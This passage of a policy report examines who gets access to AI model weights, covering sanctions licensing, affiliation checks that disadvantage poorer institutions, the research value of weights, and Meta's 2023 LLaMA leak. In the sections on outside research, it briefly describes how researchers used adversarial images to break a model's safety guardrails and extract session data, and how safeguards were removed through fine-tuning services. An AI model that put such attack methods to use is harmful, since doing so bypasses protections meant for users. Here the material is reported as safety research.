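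GitHub applied for the licence itself, so Iranian developers didn't each have to prove that they deserved an account. Even under the licence, GitHub still barred anyone on a sanctions list and any work on behalf of sanctioned governments. A freelance programmer in Isfahan therefore had a clearer right to use the site than an employee of a state laboratory.

A developer could ask for something similar for weights. OFAC (2024) encourages companies to apply for specific licences if they want to export software, services or hardware that support internet freedom in Iran and that existing permissions don't cover. Those permissions are fairly wide. The general licence, *Certain services, software, and hardware incident to communications*, lists messaging, collaboration platforms, e-learning and automated translation among the services that Americans may provide. A translation model might come close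 to fitting this list. A model that outlines objects in photographs would be hard to fit, and its developer would probably need a specific licence.

A licence to share model weights is harder to justify than GitHub's licence. GitHub can close an account if it discovers a military user, and OFAC could cancel the licence and end the service, but neither step would recover a model that someone had already downloaded. OFAC might reasonably approve a licence for small or widely copied models and refuse one for a frontier model. It also can't grant a licence that no company requests, and free downloads in Iran bring a developer no revenue to cover two years of legal work.

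### "Trusted partner" lists for hosted models

In June 2026 the US government briefly went much further than any of these rules. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before making its Mythos and Fable models available to any foreign person anywhere. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order included Anthropic's own foreign employees, and calls the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented. The government's actions concerned hosted models, whose weights never left the company, so they are evidence of government thinking rather than of how access to weights is vetted.

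Anthropic could not check each user's nationality in real time (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*), so it switched both models off for every customer in the world. Two weeks later Commerce let it restore Mythos 5 to what the commerce secretary called "certain trusted partners" in a letter quoted by Fortune (2026). According to *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026), these were all US organisations. Commerce lifted the controls entirely on June 30.

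American allies wanted to be on any future list. *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reports that leaders at the Évian summit discussed a scheme for a limited number of partners. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said in a speech that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026). China used the occasion to make a rival offer. Its top diplomat, Wang Yi, invited every country to join a new global organisation for AI cooperation, according to *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (Stan, 2026).

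The United States also has a trusted partner programme that lets companies use advanced models before their public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes membership as highly sought after and reports confusion about the programme outside the administration. The programme is a very strict affiliation check, since the government chooses the organisations and excludes everyone else by default. If officials applied the same method to weights, independent researchers could get access only through a member. A small university in Senegal would need its government or an American partner to argue its case, even though no sanctions apply to it.

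### Security and the scholars who pay for it

The security argument for country rules is fairly strong in principle. Thomas and colleagues report that US officials worry about military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere misusing advanced models. In a country where the state can compel a laboratory to cooperate, even a trustworthy researcher may not control what happens to the files. An American developer can't inspect that laboratory or easily sue it. The Entity List has an advantage over a general suspicion of foreigners because it names particular organisations and comes with stated reasons.

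*Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes officials as trying to avoid both controlling too little, which may hand military capabilities to adversaries, and controlling too much, with consequences it considers equally dire. For models that are already public, controlling too much looks like the greater danger. Just Security, a legal and policy journal, published an argument that export limits on open models would be "porous and ineffective" while harming innovation and American influence. The Llama complaint is a small example of this porousness, because the person refused had told the truth about their country, and someone planning misuse would lie.

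Asked in the discussion whether they supported the Iranian government, that person, MustafaLotfi, answered "Absolutely not" and described being stuck under a dictatorship that no other government cared to help with. Another commenter objected that "the government isn't us". Others brought up Iranian state hackers and an Iranian group's use of ChatGPT to try to influence a US election. Those threats are real, but they are weak grounds for refusing a student a model that a state hacking unit could get from any of a dozen other pages.

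The Just Security contributor recommends that policymakers assess each model's risk and choose how to release it accordingly, instead of trying to keep particular people away from public information. This seems right for models like Llama and SAM 3, where a country rule excludes scholars and adds very little safety. Country rules are easier to justify for a dangerous model whose weights few people hold, because refusing an applicant might keep the files out of a hostile laboratory. Developers can act on that distinction when they decide whether to gate a model and whether to reject applicants from China whom no law requires them to reject. They have less freedom with applicants from Iran, because they need either a licence or enough confidence in the informational-materials exemption to rely on it.

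## Why do checks that name no country still disadvantage poorer institutions?

An organization that can legally give model weights to a lecturer in Ghana may still turn her down, because the usual proof of legitimacy is easier to produce at a rich university than at a poor one.

Even a rule that admits applicants from every country can disadvantage poorer institutions. Meta's *Open Innovation AI Research Community*, a programme of workshops and joint research separate from Meta's request forms for weights, is open to professors at accredited universities anywhere in the world. Meta encourages applications from the Global South, but it also expects members to have relevant AI experience and to be able to contribute to in-person workshops. The three meetings on its published timeline took place in London and New York. A professor from Accra would need a visa and a long flight to attend, while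 a professor at Columbia could attend the New York meetings without either.

### What each signal depends on

Much of the evidence comes from companies that make DNA to order. They check customers because some sequences, known as sequences of concern, could help someone build a dangerous pathogen. *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of guidance for these companies, from the US and UK governments, an industry consortium and the International Organization for Standardization. All four recommend checking the customer's affiliation and whether the institution is legitimate. The paper also describes the screening forms of IBBIS, a biosecurity non-profit in Geneva where two of the authors work.

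An institutional email address is the most familiar signal, but it depends on a university paying for a reliable mail system and on its staff using it. DNA companies told Carter and colleagues that legitimate researchers in parts of Sub-Saharan Africa often use personal addresses, even when they work at a well-established university. Nobody has measured how common this is, but the small-college lecturer had the same problem with the AlphaFold 3 form.

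A large university has staff to maintain its public website, and its researchers get a profile page without asking. At a small college, the staff list may be years out of date or missing, so a reviewer may not find a new lecturer there.

Publications take research time, laboratory money and often a journal fee, and they have to appear where a reviewer will look. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could check customers ordering synthetic DNA against public records. The models were most accurate on European customers, possibly because English-language web pages and the publication database the models searched cover Europeans better. Requiring publications is also somewhat circular, since a researcher who can't get a model can't publish work based on it.

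IBBIS accepts grants as evidence that a customer has a real project. A grant is good evidence because a funder has already reviewed the work. But accepting grants as evidence favours people who live where funders are generous. A lecturer who runs a small project on her own laptop may also never have needed one.

Requiring biosafety committee review is sensible, but it can disadvantage reputable laboratories in countries where such review isn't standard. An early draft of IBBIS's form for sensitive orders required every established life sciences institution to have an official sign off on the project. Commenters pointed out that some highly reputable laboratories have no formal approval process, including some funded by the Institut Pasteur and by CEPI, an international vaccine funder. IBBIS changed the form so that customers without formal approval can instead offer at least two other indicators,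 such as proof that the institution is a legal entity or holds an official certification. These laboratories can now pass, but they have more paperwork to do than those with a committee.

Government permits vary in the same way, since some countries license everyone who works with recombinant DNA and others have no such licence. Even checking names against sanctions lists is less neutral than it looks. Different people share names, and reviewers have trouble matching names written in non-Latin scripts, so an innocent person may have to explain that they are not the person on the list.

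The last signal is the reviewer's familiarity with the institution, which does not appear on any form. One small foundation told NTI that it had mostly shared its biological datasets with people and groups it already knew, so it had not felt the need for formal vetting. This is natural for a small organisation, but it leaves out anyone the staff don't know. Familiarity can help in larger organisations too. Kane and Parker (2024), in *Screening State of Play*, interviewed 18 DNA companies and related organisations, one of which skipped the follow-up questions when a customer reordered a sensitive sequence it had already cleared. But none of the 18 had a list of customers who could order any such sequence automatically.

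NTI concluded in January 2026 that measures of legitimacy are often biased toward users at established, well-resourced institutions and against those at newer, poorer or less traditional ones, "particularly in the Global South." This is an expert judgement about biological AI tools and DNA orders, and it isn't based on measured refusal rates. NTI held six interviews with developers and funders who had restricted access or considered doing so, then interviewed 15 people about a draft of its proposals. More than 30 experts contributed in total, including through a workshop and written comments. Every participant NTI names worked for an organisation based in the United States or Europe. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate a bias that favours institutions like their own, but they were poorly placed to judge how often it stops researchers in the Global South.

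### How reasonable checks combine

Most legitimate applicants will pass any one of these checks. The trouble comes from requiring several at once.

Suppose a gatekeeper runs four independent checks on applicants who are all legitimate. In this invented example, an applicant from a well-funded university has a 98% chance of passing each check, and so about a 92% chance (0.98⁴) of passing all four. An applicant from a poorer university has an 80% chance of passing each check, and so only about a 41% chance (0.8⁴) of passing all four. The gatekeeper wrongly refuses about 8 of every 100 applicants from the first university and 59 of every 100 from the second, even though each check rejects at most one applicant in five.

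| Chance of passing each check (invented) | Gatekeeper requires all four | Gatekeeper accepts any two |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 41% | 97% |

The weakest assumption is that the checks are independent. A university that can't afford a mail system probably has a poor website too, so the same people will tend to fail several checks. If the overlap were complete, 80% of applicants from the poorer university would pass everything and the rest would fail everything. With partial overlap, between 41% and 80% would pass everything. Overlap therefore reduces the number of false refusals, but concentrates them on people whom the next gatekeeper will probably refuse too.

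The right-hand column of the table shows that the gap between the universities depends heavily on how a gatekeeper combines the checks. Accepting any two of the four nearly closes it. IBBIS's revised form works a little like this for institutions without a formal approval process. Accepting any two also helps dishonest applicants, who then need to fake only two signals.

A failed check doesn't have to end in refusal, either. Kane and Parker found that DNA companies follow up with customers whose orders are flagged, and a satisfactory answer can still get the order filled. Gated repositories rarely give applicants that chance, so the 41% is a better guide to automatic gates with several requirements than to DNA companies.

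### What older systems have measured

Ideally, someone would publish the number of applications, approvals and refusals by country and type of institution. The older systems fall far short of this.

DNA companies are the least open. Kane and Parker contacted 56 companies and stakeholders in late 2023, and 18 took part. Only two members of the industry's main consortium were willing to share their screening protocols in full. The study doesn't report refusal rates. Companies keep their methods secret partly so that criminals can't prepare for them, but as a result, an honest customer at an unknown institute can't find out in advance what to send. Even a willing company would have difficulty counting refusals by country, because some orders from countries such as Brazil and India come through local resellers, and the manufacturer sometimes doesn't know who the final user is.

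Acelas and colleagues provide measurements, but from simulated orders. They built profiles of 41 life sciences researchers from around the world and paired each with an imaginary order for a sequence of concern. Eight of the 41 had no institutional email address, and neither did 26 of a larger set of 134, about a fifth in both cases. The study could include only people with a publication, a patent or some other public trace. This left out researchers with thinner records, so the true share may well be higher.

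The regional results measure the screeners' mistakes, not the customers' chances of approval. In 15% of the email checks on Chinese customers, the models failed to raise a flag that the study's rules required. The rate was under 5% in every other region. Usually the model had let through a personal address belonging to an otherwise reputable researcher. These mistakes helped the customers. A model that followed the rules perfectly would have flagged more legitimate Chinese researchers, and a human would then have decided whether to ship the order, reject it or ask for more documents.

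In the study, a human expert needed about 16 minutes to review each customer, at an estimated cost of $14, and these customers had public records to find. Acelas and colleagues warn that people with little online presence face longer reviews or closer scrutiny, which could most affect researchers in low- and middle-income countries. They describe this as a likely result of relying on public information, but did not measure it.

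GISAID, a database where laboratories share genomes of influenza and some other viruses, requires an institutional email address to register. NTI cites it as an example of managed access but gives no figure for how many people the rule excludes. Any such figure would probably be too low, because people with only a Gmail address may see the requirement and not try to register.

Human genomic data has better statistics on access requests. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) publishes *Data Access Request (DAR) Approvals and Disapprovals by Data Access Committee (DAC)*, which sorts decisions by the committee that made them. These figures can show that a committee is strict, but not whether applicants from Nairobi fare worse than applicants from Boston. They also omit researchers whose requests never reach a committee. To request data from dbGaP, the NIH's genomic database, a researcher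 needs an account in the NIH's grants system, and an authorised official at the researcher's own institution must approve the request before any NIH committee reviews it. A scientist whose university has nobody registered to give that approval can't get a request to the committee, so the disapproval figures don't include them.

The European Genome-phenome Archive publishes a breakdown by country of people who have received permission to use a dataset at some point, so the figures contain no refusals. It works out most people's countries from their email domains and leaves out addresses, such as Gmail ones, that don't indicate a country. An approved researcher in Uganda who uses Gmail would therefore be missing from Uganda's count. For *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues (2024) surveyed members of data access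 committees around the world and found that they shared many of the same operational problems. The survey covered only reviewers, and the people they refused would be harder to survey.

SOMAR, the University of Michigan's archive of social media data, requires the lead researcher to be affiliated with an academic or non-profit institution and to have an email address there. It does not accept personal addresses. The researcher must also link to a profile that shows the affiliation. A page on ORCID, a free register of researchers, is acceptable, but a LinkedIn profile or a personal website is not. Someone without a suitable link can send other documents.

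For its most sensitive data, which researchers can analyse only inside a secure remote system, SOMAR also requires a doctorate or another terminal degree, evidence of ethics review, and a contract signed by the institution's legal representative. It lets some institutions outside the United States provide a dean's or department head's signature instead, and applicants without funding can write "N/A". But a lecturer whose highest degree is a master's can't lead a project on this data, even if she works at a good institution.

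According to SOMAR, most contracts take up to six weeks and some take three months. If the researcher's institution wants different wording, University of Michigan lawyers have to review it, which can add several weeks. A university whose contracts office handles such agreements every month will probably finish faster than a university whose rector has never seen one, but SOMAR doesn't break the times down by institution or country, and its guide has no approval figures.

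The claim that these checks refuse applicants from poorer institutions more often therefore rests on a well-understood mechanism, consistent testimony from people who run the checks, and a few indirect measurements. These are enough to expect a gap in refusal rates, but not to estimate its size for model weights, where there is even less evidence.

### Barriers that open weights would not remove

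Refusal explains only part of why researchers in poorer countries use these resources less. The clearest evidence comes from the Mahidol Oxford Tropical Medicine Research Unit in Thailand, which shares health data collected mostly in low- and middle-income countries. *Sharing Individual-Level Health Research Data* reports that the unit's access committee had received no requests from institutions in those countries, so it had refused none. Applicants came mainly from well-resourced groups in richer places, with good computing and the skills for complicated statistics. The paper concludes that researchers in low- and middle-income countries need more training in managing and analysing data. Some may also not have applied because they expected a refusal, but the committee's records would not show this.

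Fees are another barrier. UK Biobank, a large British collection of health data, accepts genuine researchers from universities, charities and companies anywhere in the world. Applicants pay for access, but industry grants cover the cost for those from low- and middle-income countries, and free computing credits help them analyse the data online. *UK biobank* (2023) reports more than 30,000 registered researchers, 75% of them outside the UK. Access may be inclusive, but this figure does not separate researchers in rich places such as California from those in poorer countries such as Malawi.

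The main expense of using model weights comes after the download, in hardware and expertise. NTI argues that hosted access can reach more people because the host supplies the machines and a simpler interface. Hosted access may be more useful than the weights to a biologist who only wants predictions, but it is less useful to someone who wants to study the model itself.

A gatekeeper can distinguish a lack of hardware from the barrier created by its own refusal by asking what the applicant could do with access. A department that can't afford the hardware for the largest Llama models will gain little from permission to download them. If a model is small enough to run on a personal computer, the refusal may be all that prevents a lecturer from using it.

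## What does research lose when these researchers are excluded?

How much a refusal harms research depends first on the project. Some studies, such as NTIA's example of testing an application for discrimination, need only inputs and outputs. Finding out which part of a model produces its answers requires the weights.

### Which research needs weights

The best evidence comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025), in *The Use of Open Models in Research*, picked eight families of open language models, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral. They searched for papers that named one of them in the title or abstract, and reviewed up to 100 of the most cited for each family. Of 557 papers from 2019 to 2024, 258 used a model in a way that required its weights. (Without duplicates, the figures are 516 and 242.)

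| What researchers did with the weights | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned the model for a particular task or subject | 67% |
| Examined its parameters or internal workings | 27% |
| Compressed it to run on cheaper hardware | 27% |
| Modified it in some other way | 16% |
| Continued its general training on large bodies of text | 8% |
| Combined it with another model | 8% |
| Used it to test hardware | 1% |

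The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers did several of these things.

For comparison, Miller and colleagues reviewed about 200 papers that mentioned the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3. Of these, 129 used one of the models, all by prompting it. A separate search found eight papers that had fine-tuned an OpenAI model through its API. As of June 2025, that service accepted up to 512 megabytes of training data by default, offered a few settings, and did not show users what changed inside the model. Most of the papers that fine-tuned or examined open models report work that could not have been done through this service.

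The study by Miller and colleagues is a good guide to what people do with weights, but not to how many people need them. Its figure of 258 out of 557, or about half, should not be read as the share of AI research that needs weights. They deliberately left out papers that only prompted the open models, and many of the other papers they rejected mentioned a model without using it.

In *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, Bucknall and Trager (2023) examined 66 safety papers published between 2020 and early April 2023, of which 30 came from five AI labs and 36 cited those 30. The need for weights varied by subject. Of 25 papers on interpretability, which tries to explain how models work inside, 23 relied entirely on models that were open or that the authors' organisation had built. So did all 19 papers on alignment, which tries to make models behave as their users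 want. No interpretability paper relied on an API alone, but of 15 papers on evaluating models, five used only an API and three more used a mixture.

Bucknall and Trager also interviewed 12 researchers. Seven, all based mainly at universities, said access largely determined which projects they took on. One said their lab had "settled on other projects to avoid the limitations." Another needed to fine-tune a model to see how its behaviour changed, and found the largest open models too expensive and complicated to use instead.

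These abandoned projects are the most direct evidence of lost research, although the interviewees had university posts, and the models they lacked access to were mostly closed ones that no outsider could download. An independent researcher who is denied access to a model is in much the same position, except that other people can get it.

Few researchers who are refused access to a model's weights could train a replacement. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) covers 650 notable models. Among the quarter that used the most computing power for their time, the share produced by university labs fell from around 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Academics increasingly studied models that companies had trained and released. One example is BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. In 2021, 65 papers at NeurIPS, a leading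 machine learning conference, worked with BERT or its close relatives, about 3% of the conference's papers.

### Fewer people looking for faults

More testers generally find more faults, but the benefit of adding one depends on who is already testing. Suppose 100 people test a model, and each has an independent 1% chance of noticing a certain fault. The chance that at least one notices it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Ten more testers like them would raise it to 67%. If a thousand people were already testing, ten more would make almost no difference.

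If the fault appears only in Hausa and none of the thousand testers can read Hausa, their chance of finding it is roughly zero. Ten Hausa speakers with a 10% chance each would find it about 65% of the time. The argument for a diverse group of researchers is strongest for people like these ten, who test what nobody else is testing, and much weaker for one more English-speaking tester, affiliated or not.

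Outside researchers find faults that companies have missed. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) lists many examples that came to light after a model's release, including weaknesses in languages with little training data and ways to remove a model's safeguards through the company's own fine-tuning service. Researchers can find both of these on a hosted model, without access to its weights.

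Some faults are much easier to find with the weights. Miller and colleagues describe researchers who altered images so that a model reading them would produce the output they wanted, and who succeeded over 80% of the time. One version broke the model's safety guardrails and another extracted information from the user's session. Designing such images requires the model's weights, because the attacker has to calculate how each small change to the input affects the output. Researchers from Singapore also needed more than an ordinary API to identify the layers of Llama 2 and Mistral models that mattered most for safety and edit them to resist attempts to bypass the models' safeguards.

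Most of this is evidence for the value of outside research in general. It is weaker evidence for the value of researchers without institutions, since many of the people who made these findings worked at universities and would probably pass an affiliation check. One exception described by Longpre and colleagues is an artist who reported that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". The company repeatedly suspended the artist's account. Because Midjourney is a hosted service, the artist needed only a subscription, not access to the model's weights, but few university labs would have recognised the copying as quickly.

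### Less scrutiny by people the developer did not choose

Developers can also influence research by choosing who does it. The available evidence concerns company programmes that give selected researchers access to hosted models. Longpre and colleagues report a strong impression among evaluators that knowing OpenAI employees helped people get into its programmes. Applicants without connections might hear nothing or be rejected without explanation. Short staffing may be part of the reason, since companies had assigned few people to a long queue of applications.

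This account relies on informal discussions among the paper's authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledge that the sample is skewed, because it leaves out people who had no access or had been discouraged from doing the research at all. Those people are the most likely to have been harmed by favouritism.

Harrington and Vermeulen (2024) interviewed researchers and reviewed six developers for *External researcher access to closed foundation models*. They similarly conclude that control over access lets a developer favour projects that suit its own priorities or pose less of a commercial threat. This is hard to show in a particular case, because an applicant who gets no answer can't tell whether the topic was unwelcome or the reviewer was overworked.

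An affiliation check for weights leaves less room for this kind of favouritism than a review of research proposals. Applicants don't have to describe their planned research on Google's form for AlphaFold 3 or Meta's form for SAM 3, so a reviewer has little basis for preferring friendly projects. The check can still favour some kinds of organisation. Harrington and Vermeulen point out that EU copyright law defines research organisations in a way that may leave out groups that also do advocacy, which is more common among people who study AI's effects on society. A gatekeeper that used this definition could exclude some of its most likely critics even without reviewing proposals.

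Having the weights also protects researchers from losing access after they have been approved. Longpre and colleagues found that most of the testing they knew of focused on OpenAI's models and Meta's, including Llama 2. Llama was popular partly because researchers could test their own copy without risking Meta closing their account. Independent researchers may value this more than professors do, since they have no university lawyers or press office to take up their case.

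In Bucknall and Trager's sample, 26 of the 37 papers by company researchers studied only models that their own organisation had built. University researchers can provide much of the scrutiny that independent researchers would, but Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that universities find it increasingly difficult to examine, reproduce or challenge private models. About 35% of the papers in the CSET sample had both university and company authors. These partnerships are often productive, but someone with a co-author at Meta may be more reluctant than an independent researcher to publish an embarrassing result about Llama.

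### Questions that get less attention

Researchers' employers seem to affect what they study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared generative AI papers from five large companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, adjusting the counts for each institution's share of the authors. Overall, the universities published a little over twice as many papers as the companies. On misinformation they published more than six times as many, 53 against 8, and research on bias had become almost entirely academic. On factual and coding errors, however, the companies nearly matched the universities, with 24 papers against 28.

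The universities Strauss and colleagues studied include Stanford and MIT, so the study can't show what a lecturer in Accra would choose to work on. They also mainly want outside researchers to get data on how people use AI products, rather than model weights, which don't show what users ask.

The case for access to weights is clearer for languages. Besiroglu and colleagues list under-resourced languages and neglected tropical diseases among the subjects that companies have little financial reason to pursue. Outsiders who have the weights can do some of this work themselves. In the CSET sample, researchers trained GPT-2 further on a large amount of Spanish text, and others trained Llama 2 on Chinese instructions. Researchers at Cairo University connected a model trained to read chest X-rays to a language model to draft reports for radiologists. They could not have done this through an API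 that only returns text.

A hosted fine-tuning service might be enough for some smaller languages. OpenAI's limit of 512 megabytes allows tens of millions of words of plain text, which is more than many languages have in digital form. But researchers cannot change the model's vocabulary through such a service, and a vocabulary designed mainly for English may break words in other languages into many small fragments. The provider can also change the terms, as OpenAI did when it halved its data limit from one gigabyte during Miller and colleagues' study.

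In the same study, about 65% of the papers that needed weights had an author at an American organisation and 38% had one at a Chinese organisation. Britain and Canada came next, at 6% each. Most of these models were fairly easy to download, so easy access was evidently not enough to bring many researchers from poorer countries into the highly cited literature. The method exaggerates the imbalance because it selected well-cited papers, mostly in English. But hardware and training surely matter too, as they did for the health data in Thailand that no institution in a poorer country had requested. Removing an affiliation check would therefore recover only part of the missing research.

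### What outsiders have contributed

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord who wanted to make a public equivalent of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had kept closed. *EleutherAI* (Phang, Bradley and colleagues, 2022) describes the early members as mostly software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. The group published a series of models, ending with the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX-20B, which was the largest public English-language model when it came out. It also released the Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of training text, and a testing toolkit that many other groups adopted.

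EleutherAI used computing power donated by companies such as CoreWeave to build its language models, and didn't need anyone's restricted weights. The project existed because OpenAI refused to release GPT-3, so it would be odd to count it as an example of research that closed weights prevented. But the refusal also led the volunteers to spend much of their first two years approximating a model that already existed.

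In 2020, EleutherAI was a chat server that anyone could join, which would have been a weak affiliation to list on an application for model access. By 2024, Longpre and colleagues were suggesting it as one of the non-profits that could help decide which researchers got access to company models. A gatekeeper judging the group by its status in 2020 could not have foreseen this.

The "logit lens", a simple way of looking inside a language model, is a better example of work that needed weights. Bau Lab, which studies the internal workings of AI models, credits this first attempt to interpret a GPT-like model to an anonymous 2020 blog post that used GPT-2.

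GPT-2 predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Its largest version represents each token as a list of 1,600 numbers, *h*, and passes this list through 48 layers that each adjust it. At the end, the model multiplies *h* by a large table, *W*, to get a score for each of the 50,257 tokens it knows, then turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax(*Wh*)

The softmax function makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1. The blogger's idea was to apply this last step early, to the *h* from layer 10 or layer 30, and see which token the model would have predicted if it had stopped there. The early layers often gave nonsense or a rough guess, such as a word of the right grammatical type, and later layers gradually settled on the final answer. Other researchers found that the method gave unreadable results for the early layers of one of EleutherAI's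 models, and developed a more reliable version.

Anyone who wants to do this needs both *W* and the value of *h* at each layer, and an API that returns only text provides neither. The blogger had them because OpenAI had published GPT-2's weights in full by November 2019. If OpenAI had required an affiliation, the blogger might have qualified, since an anonymous author may well have a good job, but they would have had to reveal their name and employer for what was essentially a hobby project. One reader, discussing a further experiment in the comments, noted that only OpenAI could try it on GPT-3.

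Masakhane, a network for research on African languages, began in 2019 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an African machine learning conference. *Masakhane* (2020) describes an online, continent-wide effort to improve machine translation by building a research community along with the data and tools it needed. The paper lists its authors in random order after the symbol ∀ ("for all" in logic), which represents the whole community.

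A second paper, *Participatory Research for Low-resourced Machine Translation* (2020), lists some contributors as independent and others as working at the University of Pretoria, Google Research, the South African parliament or a college of dental technology in Enugu, Nigeria. An affiliation check would probably have admitted some of this team and excluded others.

Masakhane mainly needed people who spoke the languages, text to train on and open software, so restrictions on weights would have done it little harm in 2020. A similar group starting today would more likely adapt a large existing model, and so need either the weights or a fairly generous fine-tuning service.

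The SAM 3 projects that Meta has turned away since late 2025, such as the one on microorganisms in microscope images, are smaller. A chatbot's API is not an obvious substitute for the model, and nobody knows whether the projects would have led to anything important.

### When a substitute is good enough

Defenders of affiliation checks can fairly say that most refused researchers have alternatives. Bucknall and Trager's interviewees said researchers could still do plenty of useful evaluation with prompts alone. Interpretability research needs much deeper access, but at the time most of it used small models because the methods were too immature and expensive for the largest ones. Researchers with a new compression technique can demonstrate it on any convenient open model.

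For much research, the loss depends on how much better the restricted model is than the best open one. One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees gave an example from 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 could easily keep track of made-up labels, as when a user says that *x* will stand for one word and *y* for another. Large open models did this poorly, so there was little point in studying how they did it. Developers have since released much stronger open models, including DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3, and a researcher with this question would probably no longer need GPT-4.

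In cases like this, exclusion delays research rather than preventing it. A delay of a few months is tolerable for most subjects, but less so for the safety research that Kembery and colleagues want done before models become more dangerous.

As with Llama 3.1 and AlphaFold 3, a researcher who studies the restricted model itself can't use another model instead. For example, a researcher could show that a model treats Nigerian names unfairly by prompting a hosted copy, but would need the weights to find the cause inside it. Research probably loses little, though, when one more applicant is refused an ordinary language model that has several open rivals of similar quality.

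### What the success stories can't measure

EleutherAI is famous because it succeeded, and unsuccessful volunteer groups don't usually write papers about their failures. A list of successes therefore makes outsiders look more productive than they are on average. Phang and colleagues report that even in their own group, EleutherAI, volunteers lost interest, delivered work late or never delivered it.

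Of the 66 safety papers that Bucknall and Trager collected, independent researchers wrote one, about a model they had built themselves. Independent researchers may have had little to contribute, or they may have been unable to get the models they needed. The low count could also result from the search method, which started with AI labs' publications and then followed citations. Because the count is consistent with all three explanations, it is poor evidence of whether excluding independent researchers harms research.

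A developer could measure the value of admitting outsiders at fairly low cost. For a low-risk model, it could take applicants who failed only the affiliation check, approve half at random, and compare what the two halves had published a year or two later. Random selection matters because applicants chosen by a reviewer would probably have done better anyway. The developer would also learn how many refused applicants had managed perfectly well with another model.

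Even then, the average might be a poor guide. Most approved applicants, with or without an institution, will probably publish nothing influential, while a few may produce something like the logit lens. A developer can't tell from an application form who those few will be. The same is true of misuse, where one applicant in many thousands could account for nearly all the harm, so the case for an affiliation check depends on whether it would stop that person.

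## How much security does an affiliation check provide?

Feldman and colleagues make the most detailed argument for relying on institutions in their scheme for hosted biological design tools. They argue that a university vets its researchers when it hires them and sees them at work, so it can judge better than a software company whether one of them should have a dangerous tool. It can also supervise them afterwards and punish them.

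### Three tiers of checks

In the first of Feldman and colleagues' three tiers, the institution itself checks the researcher and the project. The host's requirements for the institution depend on the tool. They could be fairly low for a small protein language model, but for a model that can design whole genomes, the host might accept only institutions that have shown they can oversee such work. Feldman and colleagues want to penalize institutions as well as individuals. A host could cut off a university that repeatedly vouched for people who misused the tool, and hosts could share lists of excluded users to keep them from moving to another platform.

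In the second tier, the host's software compares each new design with known pathogens and looks for hazardous functions. If there is a match, the host can freeze the design while a person compares it with the researcher's declared purpose, but the user isn't blocked automatically. For example, someone developing an influenza vaccine has a good reason to generate sequences that resemble viral proteins, but someone who claimed to be analysing mitochondrial genomes does not.

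In the third tier, the host monitors use over a longer period for repeated flags, odd patterns and other signs that the work doesn't match its description. A person then decides whether to suspend the account.

Feldman and colleagues expect these measures to inconvenience few legitimate users. They argue that people outside biology who have no institution should not use the most dangerous tools alone, just as they should not work unsupervised with live pathogens, but that an institution could sponsor them.

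Feldman and colleagues say the scheme's main strength is deterring people who act alone. They acknowledge that a state with enough money could set up a front institution to vouch for its own staff. This is a realistic worry, because two experts interviewed for GAO's *Human Genomic Data* (2025) said that Chinese businesses had used front companies or frequent name changes to get genetic data. A researcher with a real job could also misuse a tool slowly and carefully enough to escape notice. The scheme does nothing about models that anyone can download, so Feldman and colleagues conclude that developers must not make these tools open source.

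A gatekeeper that gives out weights has only the first tier, the identity check, and Feldman and colleagues don't think that is enough by itself. They write that checking identity without monitoring cannot detect gradual misuse, and that an institution sees too little of how its researchers use a model to be a complete safeguard. Their main comparison is with banks, which check a new customer's identity and then keep monitoring the account.

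Even the best American precedent for trusting institutions, the Federal Select Agent Program, also screens individuals. Under the program, which regulates work with dangerous pathogens and toxins, laboratories must register, appoint a responsible official and control who gets access, and the Justice Department carries out a security risk assessment of each person.

### The LLaMA leak of 2023

Meta screened applicants before giving them access to LLaMA, the first of its Llama language models. In *Introducing LLaMA* (February 24, 2023), it offered four models, the largest with 65 billion parameters, under a non-commercial research licence. Meta would decide case by case whether to grant access to academic researchers; people affiliated with organisations in government, civil society and academia; and industry research laboratories around the world. Independent researchers didn't clearly belong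 to any of these groups.

A week later, on March 3, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, somebody asked Meta to add a link to the leaked files to its own code page. A Meta spokesperson said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended the release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution thought Meta had ended up in the worst possible position, because most of the public still didn't have the model but any malicious person who looked for it could get it.

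Meta's check contained these weights for about a week at most before they leaked. After that, anyone willing to use a leaked copy could find one, so refusing an applicant protected very little and mostly affected people who wanted to follow the rules.

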